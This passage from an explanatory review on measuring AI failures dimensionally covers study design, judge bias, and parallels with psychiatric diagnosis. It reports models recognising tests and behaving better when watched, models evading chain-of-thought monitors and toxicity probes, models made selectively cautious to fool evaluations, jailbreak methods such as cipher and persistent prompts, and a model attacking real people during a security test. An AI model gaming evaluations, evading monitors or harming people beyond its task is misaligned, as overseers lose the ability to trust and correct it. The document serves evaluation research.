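Rules for the most capable models treat severe risks separately. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, lists four severe risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign it must judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set separate thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. These lists reflect which harms people most want to prevent, so they are not evidence that the harms have separate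 causes.

### What a list of separate tests leaves out

Separate tests can find only the failures someone has thought to test for. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered explicit agreement with a user's factual errors, 12 covered open praise for the user's abilities or character, and only one covered subtler deference to the user, such as lowering standards. Researchers who measured excessive praise found it in 12% to 32% of responses from four current models. A model could have passed the usual sycophancy tests and still flattered its users often.

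A broad measure might not have done better. It can detect a failure nobody has named yet only if that failure shares a cause with something it already measures, and the steering experiments suggest that praise and agreement are largely separate. Neither strategy would detect a new failure with its own mechanism.

The other weakness of separate tests is that a developer may improve the score on one without removing the cause of the failure. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues point out that the model was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which uses open-ended requests for advice. OpenAI may have reduced one symptom of a common cause without removing that cause, or it may have fixed one kind of sycophancy while ELEPHANT measures another kind with a different cause. We can't tell which from the two scores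 alone.

Treating one mechanism can sometimes replace many separate patches. Chua and colleagues trained models to recognise harm and refuse together, both while reading a request and while writing the answer. Across four kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate fell to less than a quarter of its previous level in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the models did not refuse more harmless requests. The researchers could design this remedy only because earlier work had separated two causes that a jailbreak score combines.

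## How should a study be designed to detect a shared cause?

An evaluator who suspects that several failures share a cause has to choose what to compare and rule out other reasons the failures occur together. Unrelated models are usually the scarcest resource, because only a few dozen developers train models from scratch, while prompts are easy to add.

### Choose what varies

A study can detect a cause only if that cause varies within the study. Researchers can use four kinds of variation, each suited to a different question.

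| What varies | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Do models that often fail in one way also tend to fail in another? | Developer, capability and training all differ at once |
| Fine-tunes | Which failures change when the training data change? | The answer may apply only to deliberately damaged models |
| Training checkpoints | Which change comes first? | Neighbouring checkpoints are almost the same model |
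| Random seeds | How much do failures vary by chance, and do they vary together? | Training a model several times is expensive |

Released models are the natural choice for explaining the failures users meet, but studying them gives only correlations. Researchers can run experiments by fine-tuning models themselves. In EMERGE, for example, Domingues and colleagues gave each harmful fine-tune and its matched control the same prompts, settings and random seed, so that only the training answers differed.

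However, they trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and the result of a single run depends partly on chance. In the 2025 paper *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, one small Llama model had a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82 after the same training, depending on the seed. A researcher who trained once on each of two datasets and found a gap of 0.05 between the scores couldn't attribute it to the data.

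Checkpoints help only if researchers save them early enough. Nadaf measured misalignment after a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all of the harmful training, and found rates of 30.0%, 29.0%, 27.7% and 27.7%. Misalignment had stopped rising by the first measurement, so these four checkpoints can't show whether an internal change came before the rise.

Repeating training with different random seeds shows how much variation to expect by chance in the other comparisons. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a single model's average jailbreak rate estimated the long-run average for its training data with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The standard deviation between datasets was about the same, at 3.5 points. Using three pretraining runs per dataset cut the standard error to 1.99 points.

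Comparing models that differ only in their random seed could also help to find shared causes. These models have the same developer, data and size, so if the more sycophantic ones were also jailbroken more often, differences in company policy couldn't be the reason.

### Count independent models, not prompts

More prompts make each model's score more precise but don't increase the number of models. If two failures have a correlation of 0.30 across 20 unrelated models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.66, even with a million prompts per model.

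Once each model has been tested on enough prompts, an evaluator should spend the remaining budget on testing more models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten prompts, each chosen based on the model's earlier responses, could replace several of their full benchmarks at 1% to 3% of the cost. In item response theory, a prompt is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of passing it. A prompt with a 98% chance of success provides less than a tenth as much information, if it discriminates between models equally well.

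Small panels of models can give misleading correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared how well models recognise harmless records of AI agents at work with how safely they act as agents themselves. Among the first seven models the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but among 18 models it was 0.02. When seven of the 18 were drawn at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

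Related models add less information than unrelated ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this kind of overlap among AI judges with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. For models that come in equal families, the formula becomes

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and r is the within-family correlation, which measures how closely the scores of two relatives resemble each other. With r at 0, every model counts in full. With r at 1, each family counts as one model.

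Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' factor analysis used 134 models. If these came from 20 equal-sized families with a within-family correlation of 0.5, each family would have 6.7 members on average. The models would then carry as much information as 134 / (1 + 5.7 × 0.5), or about 35, unrelated models. Even if those 20 families released thousands more models, this effective number would never exceed 40. If the 134 models instead came from 67 families of two, with the same correlation, the effective number would be about 89.

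Strictly, these figures apply to an average, such as the mean jailbreak rate. The effective sample size falls less for a correlation between two failures, because the reduction depends on the product of the two within-family correlations. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the effective sample size is about 55. The smallest correlation the study can detect at the 1% level with 80% power still rises from 0.29 to about 0.44.

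### How alike are related models?

Chang and colleagues' experiment gives a direct estimate of the within-family correlation because they controlled what the models had in common. Their breakdown of the differences in average jailbreak rates implies a correlation of about 0.49 between two models with the same data but different pretraining runs, and about 0.81 between two built on the same run (49% from the data plus 32% from the run). The estimates are rough (the 95% interval for the data's share is 12% to 70%), but they make 0.5 a reasonable working figure. If the correlation were 0.81, the 134 models would provide only as much information as 24 independent ones.

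Most other research asks a different question, which is whether two models fail on the same items.

- *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. Their accuracy on individual questions correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across families.
- *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports median correlations between 0.68 and 0.78 for three kinds of model family.
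- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models estimate unfamiliar quantities. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike.
- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses.

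An evaluator shouldn't use these figures as r in Kish's formula, which needs the similarity between models' overall scores. The figures are high partly because some questions are hard for every model, which makes even unrelated models look alike. They do show that models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that errors were more similar among models from the same company, but also among more accurate models, regardless of company.

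Researchers can avoid choosing a value for r by resampling whole families or developers when they calculate confidence intervals. *Safety, or Just Capability?* did this for two tests of harmful compliance, which correlated at 0.72 across 19 models after an adjustment for knowledge. The interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the true strength of the relationship remained very uncertain despite the large estimate.

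### Separate the failure from the judge

Two failures can also appear related because the same judge scored both and was more lenient to some models than to others. On questions with known answers, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own developer, because the judge and the model made the same mistakes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that switching the judging model could shift leniency by as much as 56.1 percentage points, but leniency that applies equally to every model raises all the scores without changing the correlations.

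Psychologists address this problem with a multitrait-multimethod design, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. The researcher measures several traits by several methods in every combination, then compares the correlations. In a study of AI misbehaviour, the traits are types of failure and the methods are judges.

Suppose two judges each score two failures, and every score has a variance of 1. In the first case, the two failures are unrelated. The model's real tendency to fail contributes 0.5 of each score's variance, the judge's bias towards that model contributes 0.3, and noise contributes 0.2. In the second case, the judges have no such bias. The real tendency and noise contribute 0.5 each, and the two tendencies correlate at 0.6 because they share a cause.

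| Scores compared | Correlation with judge bias only | Correlation with a shared cause only |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, different judges | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Different failures, same judge | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Different failures, different judges | 0.00 | 0.30 |

A study with one judge sees only the middle row, where the two explanations give the same number. The bottom row separates them.

Existing benchmarks rarely allow this comparison because each comes with its own scorer, so the factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found could reflect scoring methods. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* used statistical methods to try to separate the effect of scoring format from that of the concept measured, in benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. In an analysis that split benchmarks by whether they use a language model as judge, sharing a format strongly predicted that two benchmarks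 would rank models alike (a coefficient of 0.526), but sharing a concept did not (−0.058). With three categories of format, sharing a concept did predict similar rankings, but about half as strongly as sharing a format (0.138 compared with 0.275). This is weaker evidence than a crossed design would give, because the benchmarks also differed in other ways.

Crossing failures with judges takes little extra work, because every judge can score the same saved responses. Finding judges with different biases is harder. If the two judges' biases in the example correlated at 0.4, the bottom-left figure would be 0.12, and a researcher might mistake it for evidence of a weak shared cause.

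Language models tend to make the same errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so by Kish's formula the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

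A better design uses different kinds of scorer, such as a language model, a fixed rule and people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings of 300 responses as the main standard and language model ratings as a secondary one. It also barred each language model from rating models made by the same developer.

Scoring rules can make failure rates correlate even when the judges make no mistakes. EMERGE counts a refusal as good behaviour when measuring dangerous content, abusive content, weapons and hostility towards humans, but excludes refusals when measuring the other four failures. Training that made a model refuse less could therefore raise the first four rates together. Refusing less would be a real shared cause, but a much narrower one than a general disposition to misbehave, so Domingues and colleagues also report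 how often each model refuses.

### Allow for difficulty and ability

Some requests get past almost any safeguard, and this alone can make separate safeguards appear to share a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this effect. They tested seven safeguards on the language model Vicuna-7B, one at a time, including a filter for unusual text, detectors that read the model's activations, and a "guard" model that classifies prompts and responses. For each safeguard and each of 100 kinds of harmful behaviour, an automated attack searched for prompts that would get past the safeguard and produce the behaviour.

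The guard model stopped nearly everything. Among the other six safeguards, behaviours that got past one tended to get past the others, with an average correlation of 0.585. But many of the same behaviours were also easy to produce with no safeguard at all. After the researchers adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded against the undefended model, the correlation fell to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. The researchers also estimated the correlation that would appear if the safeguards had nothing in common except the difficulty of the behaviours. This was 0.487, or 83% of the observed figure.

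These percentages depend on the model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the study on Llama 2, which resists attacks better, the share explained by difficulty fell by about half.

They also ran the same attack several times on the undefended model. The results of different runs correlated at 0.620, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that level. Without this control, a correlation of 0.585 would have looked like strong evidence of a common flaw in the safeguards. Any study of shared causes can include a similar control by repeating each measurement.

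Difficulty creates a correlation when a study compares requests, as this one did. When a study compares models on the same prompts, every model faces the same difficulty, so a correlation can't come from difficulty but can come from general ability. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.66 between tasks across 45 models. Controlling for each model's average on the remaining tasks reduced it to 0.09.

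Safety researchers shouldn't copy that adjustment exactly. If deference caused sycophancy, jailbreaks and hallucination, a model's average on the other failures would partly measure deference, and controlling for it would remove the cause they were looking for. They should measure ability with separate tests and report the correlations with and without adjusting for ability, since knowledge may itself be a shared cause.

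### Measure too little and too much

Most safety benchmarks don't use a graded scale. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that passed or failed, a measure that counts a mildly bad answer the same as a disastrous one. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity.

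A one-sided test can also reward a model for giving the same answer every time. R-Judge, which asks models whether records of AI agents' actions are safe, uses a score called F1 that ignores correct "safe" verdicts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* points out that a model answering "unsafe" to every record would get 0.690, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested got, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

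Many traits cause failures at both extremes. If a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, a reckless model might explain how to deliberately produce a toxic gas, while an overcautious one might refuse to give an ordinary safety warning. Whether more caution is better therefore depends on the model.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, developed a response curve for such traits, which they call propensities. Ordinary item response theory assumes that a higher level of the trait always improves the chance of success. Their model gives each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

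P = A × L(k(θ − l)) × L(k(u − θ)), where L(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

θ is the model's level on the trait, and k sets how sharply success falls off at the limits. The constant A makes success certain at the midpoint. The first L term is low when the model has too little of the trait, and the second is low when it has too much.

For the question about cleaners, let θ measure caution, with limits at −2 and 2 and k = 2. A model at 0 always gives a good answer. The chance of a good answer is about 52% at either limit and about 12% at −3 or 3. A study with half its models at −3 and half at 3 would therefore find no correlation between caution and success.

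Other requests have only one limit, so the curve takes its ordinary form. A plainly harmful request has only a lower limit on caution, and its curve rises. A harmless request that looks dangerous has only an upper limit, and its curve falls. Testing a model on all three kinds of request therefore shows where it lies on the scale, which its average score would not.

The choice of curve can change the number of causes a study finds. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that refusal and over-refusal needed separate traits more than any other pair of concepts. But its shared-trait model allowed only a trait that improves both benchmark scores, so it couldn't represent caution, which improves one and worsens the other.

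Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their approach by prompting models from six families to be, for example, more or less risk-averse, or more willing to answer questions beyond their knowledge. A language model set the limits for each question using written rubrics. Propensities estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and combining them with capabilities gave the best predictions. The method may work less well on released models, because models prompted to extremes are easier to tell apart than ordinary ones.

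The materials for wider use are also still rough. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides rubrics and questions for 28 propensities, including agreeableness and conformity. When a language model estimated the acceptable range for each question, its estimate exactly matched the intended range 30.5% of the time and came within one level at both ends 83.2% of the time. None of the questions was designed to have both a lower and an upper limit, so researchers would need another source for questions like the one about cleaners.

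### Predict a failure the study left out

A factor that summarises three failures may only describe the data that produced it. A better test is to leave one failure out, estimate the factor from the rest, and use that factor to predict the omitted failure.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested 79 models on 12 categories of prompt, one of them harmless. They found the five models that responded most like a target model to prompts from one category, then used those five to predict the target's jailbreak rate in other categories. The predictions were always more accurate than the average rate for all models. For most categories, they were also more accurate than a much harder baseline, the average for other models from the same company.

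Responses to the harmless prompts predicted jailbreak rates about as well as responses to a typical harmful category. This is useful for testers but makes the cause harder to identify. The predictions may reflect a general tendency to comply, or only a style shared by models with a common origin. To tell which, researchers would have to leave out whole model families as well as categories, so that no relative of the target model could contribute to the prediction. The harmful categories all concerned jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show that the same tendency would predict sycophancy or hallucination.

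Researchers could estimate a deference factor from sycophancy and jailbreak scores in 25 model families, then use it to predict how often models in five other families make up an answer when they should admit ignorance. The prediction should be more accurate than one based on capability alone. The researchers should also name in advance a failure that the factor should not predict, such as errors caused by false training data.

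### Change the cause

A factor can predict failures without causing them. To test whether it causes them, the researcher has to change the factor, by steering or by training, and check that the predicted failures change while the others stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o with different features produced different sets of misbehaviour, which shows that such specific predictions are possible.

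The comparison condition matters as much as the intervention. When Nadaf removed a random set of directions instead, misalignment barely changed, so the effect didn't come from removing just any directions. Nadaf also tested whether the intervention worked by changing how much the model behaved like an assistant, since the directions it removed overlapped with the one that represents the ordinary assistant character. When Nadaf removed only the part that didn't overlap, misalignment still fell to zero.

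It is harder to show that the other behaviours stay the same, because a small study will usually find no significant change whether or not there is one. Suppose a model has a hallucination rate of 30% both before and after the intervention. With 144 independent answers each time, as many as Haseeb and Tahir collected per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the change is about ±11 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 650 answers each time. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a change they would count as negligible.

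These answers establish the effect only in the one model they come from. The researcher again needs several model families, and several seeds if the intervention involves training.

### A compact design

Choosing models by category saves effort, but it can distort the correlations. Suppose two unrelated failures each affect half of all models. Among models with at least one of the failures, a third have only the first, a third only the second and a third both, so the failures correlate at −0.5. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a real case in which two capability benchmarks correlated at −0.64 in a subset of 188 models but at 0.50 in the full set of 4,576.

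The following design therefore estimates the shared score before selecting any models by category.

1. Take two models from each of 30 families, without regard to how they behave. With a within-family correlation of 0.5, the 60 models are worth 40 unrelated ones for an average and 48 for a correlation. That is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.5 between two failures, but not one of 0.3, which would need about 125 unrelated models.
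2. Give every model 400 prompts for each of four failures, such as sycophancy, jailbreaks, hallucination and over-refusal, and measure capability separately. Include prompts that punish too little caution and prompts that punish too much. Repeat some of the prompts to estimate the noise.
3. Have two language models from different developers score all 96,000 responses, and have people score a random sample. Estimate the shared score from correlations between different failures scored by different judges. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole families, and check whether the score predicts a failure left out of the estimate.
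4. Choose about 20 models with accessible activations by category: some with a high rate of one failure, some with high rates of several, and some with low rates of all four. Measure the proposed cause inside each model and relate it to the continuous scores, not to the labels used for selection. Weight the models to correct for the selection when estimating how strong the relationship is in general.
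5. Change the proposed cause in models from several families, with a random change of the same size for comparison, and measure all four failures again.

The study should report each model's shared score and confidence interval alongside the four separate failure rates. Two models with the same shared score can still fail in different ways, as EMERGE's fine-tunes did. The separate rates also help a developer account for how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For Claude 3 Haiku, this gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hateful content, although the model refused more than 95% of both kinds of request in testing.

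## Where does the comparison with psychiatric symptoms break down?

Language models are easier to experiment on than patients because researchers can copy a model, change one thing and compare the copies. But a model's scores are harder to interpret, because its failure rate depends on who wrote the prompts, it may recognise the test, and its developer may have trained it to score well. Most of these problems affect category benchmarks as well as dimensional measures.

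### Models can be copied

A psychiatrist who suspects that an event changed a patient can compare the patient with their earlier self or with people who didn't experience the event, but neither comparison holds everything else constant. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) points out that a model can be compared with an identical copy that never had the experience. Models choose their words partly at random, so researchers have to compare repeated runs, but any consistent difference between the copies must come from the experience.

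An experiment in an earlier preprint by the same researchers shows how closely the histories of two models can be matched. In each of 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model, both copies carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In all 16 pairs, that copy later learned a new task faster than the other. If it made no difference whether rewards depended on actions, this result would occur about once in 65,000 repeats of the experiment.

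This is a clear advantage for anyone looking for shared causes, although a thousand copies of one model are still one model.

### Failure rates depend on the prompts

Epidemiologists can ask how common insomnia is because people sleep badly whether or not anyone tests them. A model's jailbreak rate, however, is defined only for a chosen set of prompts, and attackers keep searching for prompts that work.

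Suppose a researcher tests four models with two kinds of jailbreak. Persistent prompts repeat a harmful request until a deferential model gives in. Cipher prompts write the request in code, which works best on models that are capable enough to read it. The models have these failure rates:

| Model | Sycophancy | Persistent jailbreaks | Cipher jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 60% |
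| B | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| D | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The overall jailbreak rate depends on how many prompts of each kind the benchmark contains, and so does its correlation with sycophancy.

| Share of persistent prompts | A | B | C | D | Average | Correlation with sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 17% | 31% | 29% | 23% | 0.89 |
| Two-thirds | 27% | 33% | 33% | 27% | 30% | 0.00 |
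| 10% | 55% | 73% | 39% | 21% | 47% | −0.79 |

The models are the same in every row, but a researcher might conclude from the first mix that jailbreaks and sycophancy share a cause, and from the last that they are opposites. Model D's ranking also changes, from second worst to best.

This hurts any overall score, but especially a search for shared causes, which starts from correlations. Reporting each kind of prompt separately solves the problem here, because sycophancy correlates at 0.89 with persistent jailbreaks and at −0.80 with cipher jailbreaks, whatever the mix of prompts. Item response theory can put models that answered different prompts on a common scale, but only when all the prompts measure the same trait, and these don't.

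### Who decides what counts as a fault?

For most disorders, the DSM requires symptoms to cause significant distress or impairment. Similarly, the philosopher Jerome Wakefield defines a disorder as a dysfunction that harms the person who has it. A patient's own suffering therefore provides some check on other people's opinions, although social attitudes still influence diagnosis. For example, the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973.

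AI failures have no such check. Schulz and Scheuber leave open whether a machine can be harmed at all. Developers worry about harm to users and bystanders, but users may enjoy the flattery that a benchmark counts as a failure.

The same response can also be right for one customer and wrong for another. Suppose a model refuses 60% of questions about lethal doses of common medicines. A hospital pharmacy that needs the answers would record a failure rate of 60%, while a children's homework service that wants every such question refused would record 40%. This difference favours dimensional measures, because a score for caution describes the model, and each customer can then decide how much caution is appropriate. The measurement requires a value judgement only when someone combines several scores and has to choose their weights.

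### What is the patient?

A psychiatric diagnosis describes a person, but a model's score might describe the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the assistant character it usually plays, or a single conversation under one system prompt.

Schulz and Scheuber suggest checking whether a behaviour remains in a new conversation with nothing carried over. If it does, it is in the weights; otherwise, it depended on the earlier text. They apply this test to a 2025 study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 scored in the range for low or no anxiety when it saw only the questions, and in the high-anxiety range after reading a story about a trauma such as a military ambush. Its weights never changed, so a new conversation would have removed the effect, whereas emergent misalignment persists in a new conversation.

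Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview included an assessment by a psychiatrist who had talked with the model for about 20 hours. Fukui (2026), in *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?*, notes that the sessions came in blocks of four to six hours, each within a single context window (the text a model can read at once). Unless someone supplied notes, the model began each block with no memory of the previous one.

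Fukui, a psychiatrist, is more concerned with the choice of framework. The assessment used psychodynamic theory, which looks for unconscious conflicts, and described a neurotic "compulsion to perform". Fukui shows that a psychiatrist using DSM terms might have called the same behaviour perfectionism with sensitivity to rejection, and a cognitive therapist might have inferred a belief that one's worth depends on competence. These descriptions imply different causes, and the behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

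A dimensional score is unreliable when it is unclear whether it describes a model, a model under one system prompt, or a single conversation, but better sampling can fix much of this. Suppose sycophancy scores have a variance of 1 between models, 2 between system prompts for the same model, and 5 between conversations under the same prompt. If a researcher tests each model in 100 conversations under one randomly chosen system prompt, the reliability of its score is 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.05), or 0.33. Splitting the same 100 conversations evenly across ten system prompts raises the reliability to 1 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.05), or 0.80. However, averaging does not help when an activation direction reverses its meaning because the model is playing a different character.

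### Models that recognise a test

A test score is useful only if the test measures the underlying trait in the same way in every context compared, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. The condition fails if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them than in ordinary use. People also change their behaviour when they guess what an experiment is about, but a model may be able to guess from the wording of a single prompt.

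The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes adding one line to a task designed to tempt models to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the two models doubled, from 23 to 46 percentage points. The blogger calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task.

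Telling a model that it is in ordinary use doesn't reliably stop it from classifying an interaction as a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models told this still classified between 15% and 55% of interactions as tests. Prompts written in the style of AI researchers, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with prompts in ordinary language.

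Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. Baek and colleagues argue that some models misbehave because they detect that researchers are looking for misbehaviour, which would be a form of sycophancy. The usual explanation is scheming, in which a model hides its real goals to avoid being retrained. Baek and colleagues measured and steered internal features associated with each explanation, but could not separate the two. If they are right, this sycophancy could raise failure rates on many benchmarks at once and look like a shared cause of the failures, although ordinary users might never see the effect.

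Developers have begun to measure test recognition, but its effect on behaviour is harder to measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Correcting the scores would require that estimate.

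Misbehaviour still counts as evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

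### Spotting suspicious patterns of answers

Psychologists have long had to detect patients who fake poor memory. In one method, they show the patient some items, then ask which of two options the patient saw before. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, so a score far below half suggests the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues adapted a related method, person-fit statistics, to language models. The method uses item response theory to check whether a model's pattern of answers is plausible given its overall score. Suppose a model at a given level has a 90%, 80%, 30% and 10% chance of passing four prompts respectively. Passing only the two easy ones has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.45. Passing only the two hard ones has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.0006. Both patterns give a score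 of two out of four, but the second is 756 times less likely.

The researchers told models in the system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction with every prompt, some only with prompts about the kind of harm they handled worst, and some only with prompts containing a trigger phrase. The researchers set the detector to also flag 10% of ordinary models.

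| When the model became more cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only on its weakest kind of harm | 90% |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 97% |
| On every prompt | 35% |

A model made more cautious on every prompt answers much like an ordinary cautious model, so its pattern of answers often doesn't reveal the change. Comparing its trait level with an earlier estimate for the same model is a better way to detect it. The median increase was 1.69 on the trait scale, enough to raise the chance of passing a prompt with a discrimination of 1 from 50% to 84%. Checking both the answer pattern and the trait level caught 94% to 97% of the altered models, whichever prompts the change affected.

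If five models in 100 were selectively cautious, person-fit would flag four or five of them along with nine or ten ordinary models, so most of its alarms would be false. The earlier estimate is useful only if the model behaved normally at the time, which rules out a model that has recognised every test since its release. These models were also following an instruction, so the results don't show that either check would detect a model trained to evade it.

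More detailed measurement has an advantage here, because reducing a category benchmark to one percentage discards the pattern of answers that such a check needs.

### Measures that stop working

Researchers use a reasoning model's written thinking as evidence of how it reached its answer, but that evidence is becoming weaker. UK AISI's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that solve harder problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to. In simulated tests, recent models also more often got past monitors that saw only their actions.

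Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing even when nobody intends it to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over what it writes. A researcher who finds fewer signs of deception in a newer model's written reasoning therefore can't tell whether the model has become more honest or just writes down less of its reasoning.

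Developers can also train against a measure deliberately. The sycophancy direction from earlier, (0.6, 0.8), gives a model with activation (4, 3) a score of 4.8. Training that penalises the score could move the activation to (4, −3), where the score is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. If only the first number in the activation affects flattery, the model would flatter users as much as before, despite scoring zero for sycophancy.

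*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested whether this happens in practice by training models against probes that detect toxic language. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. One method added a penalty based on the probe while training the model on toxic text. Toxicity rose slightly less than it would have without the penalty, but the model partly evaded the probe. The other method trained the model to prefer some responses over others, and the probe kept working.

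New probes trained after the fine-tuning consistently detected toxicity with high accuracy, so the activations still contained the information, even where the old probe could no longer detect it properly. Researchers should therefore fit a new probe after training before concluding that a cause is gone. But the study couldn't establish whether preference training had removed the toxic reasoning or only stopped it from affecting the model's answers.

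A model can be trained for thousands of steps against the measures used to assess it. Patients can learn what to say on a questionnaire, but nobody optimises their brains against a scan in this way. Such training makes every kind of measure less reliable, and a single activation direction is especially vulnerable because it is so narrow. Combining several probes helped only slightly in the toxicity study. Keeping some measures out of training altogether would give a more independent check.

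### The case for a closer parallel

Some researchers think that the similarity between language models and patients goes beyond how both are measured. In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) claim to have found networks inside 12 models in which symptoms sustain one another. They don't claim that the models suffer. One co-author, Denny Borsboom, proposed the network theory of mental disorders.

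The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to find features for 12 symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity. Each model then answered the same 30 questions about these symptoms in each of 50 rounds. For each question, it could see only its answers to the other 29 from the previous round. The researchers used steering to strengthen one symptom during the first 25 rounds, then stopped steering for the rest.

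Steering the model to strengthen one symptom activated others, mostly within the same disorder, and many stayed active after the steering stopped. The model was also worse at following an instruction to respond normally when several symptoms were active than when only one was, even with the strength of activation held equal. This difference was greater in larger models. If AI failures reinforce one another like this, a common factor could fit them even if they had no common cause.

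However, the persistence has a simpler explanation. After the steering stopped, the gloomy answers the model had just written were still in its context, and gloomy text tends to be followed by more gloomy text. Starting a new conversation, without those answers, would presumably have ended the effect. The grouping of symptoms is also unsurprising, since people often write about guilt and low mood together.

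Lee and colleagues reply that a model trying to keep its text consistent should resist correction most when only one symptom is active, because that text is the most consistent. They found the opposite in the larger models. But several related symptoms may describe a more recognisable character than one does, and the model may have been playing that character. Lee and colleagues consider personas too vague to test. OpenAI's toxic persona feature suggests that they can be tested, because researchers can remove such a feature and see whether the behaviour remains.

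### What would count as evidence?

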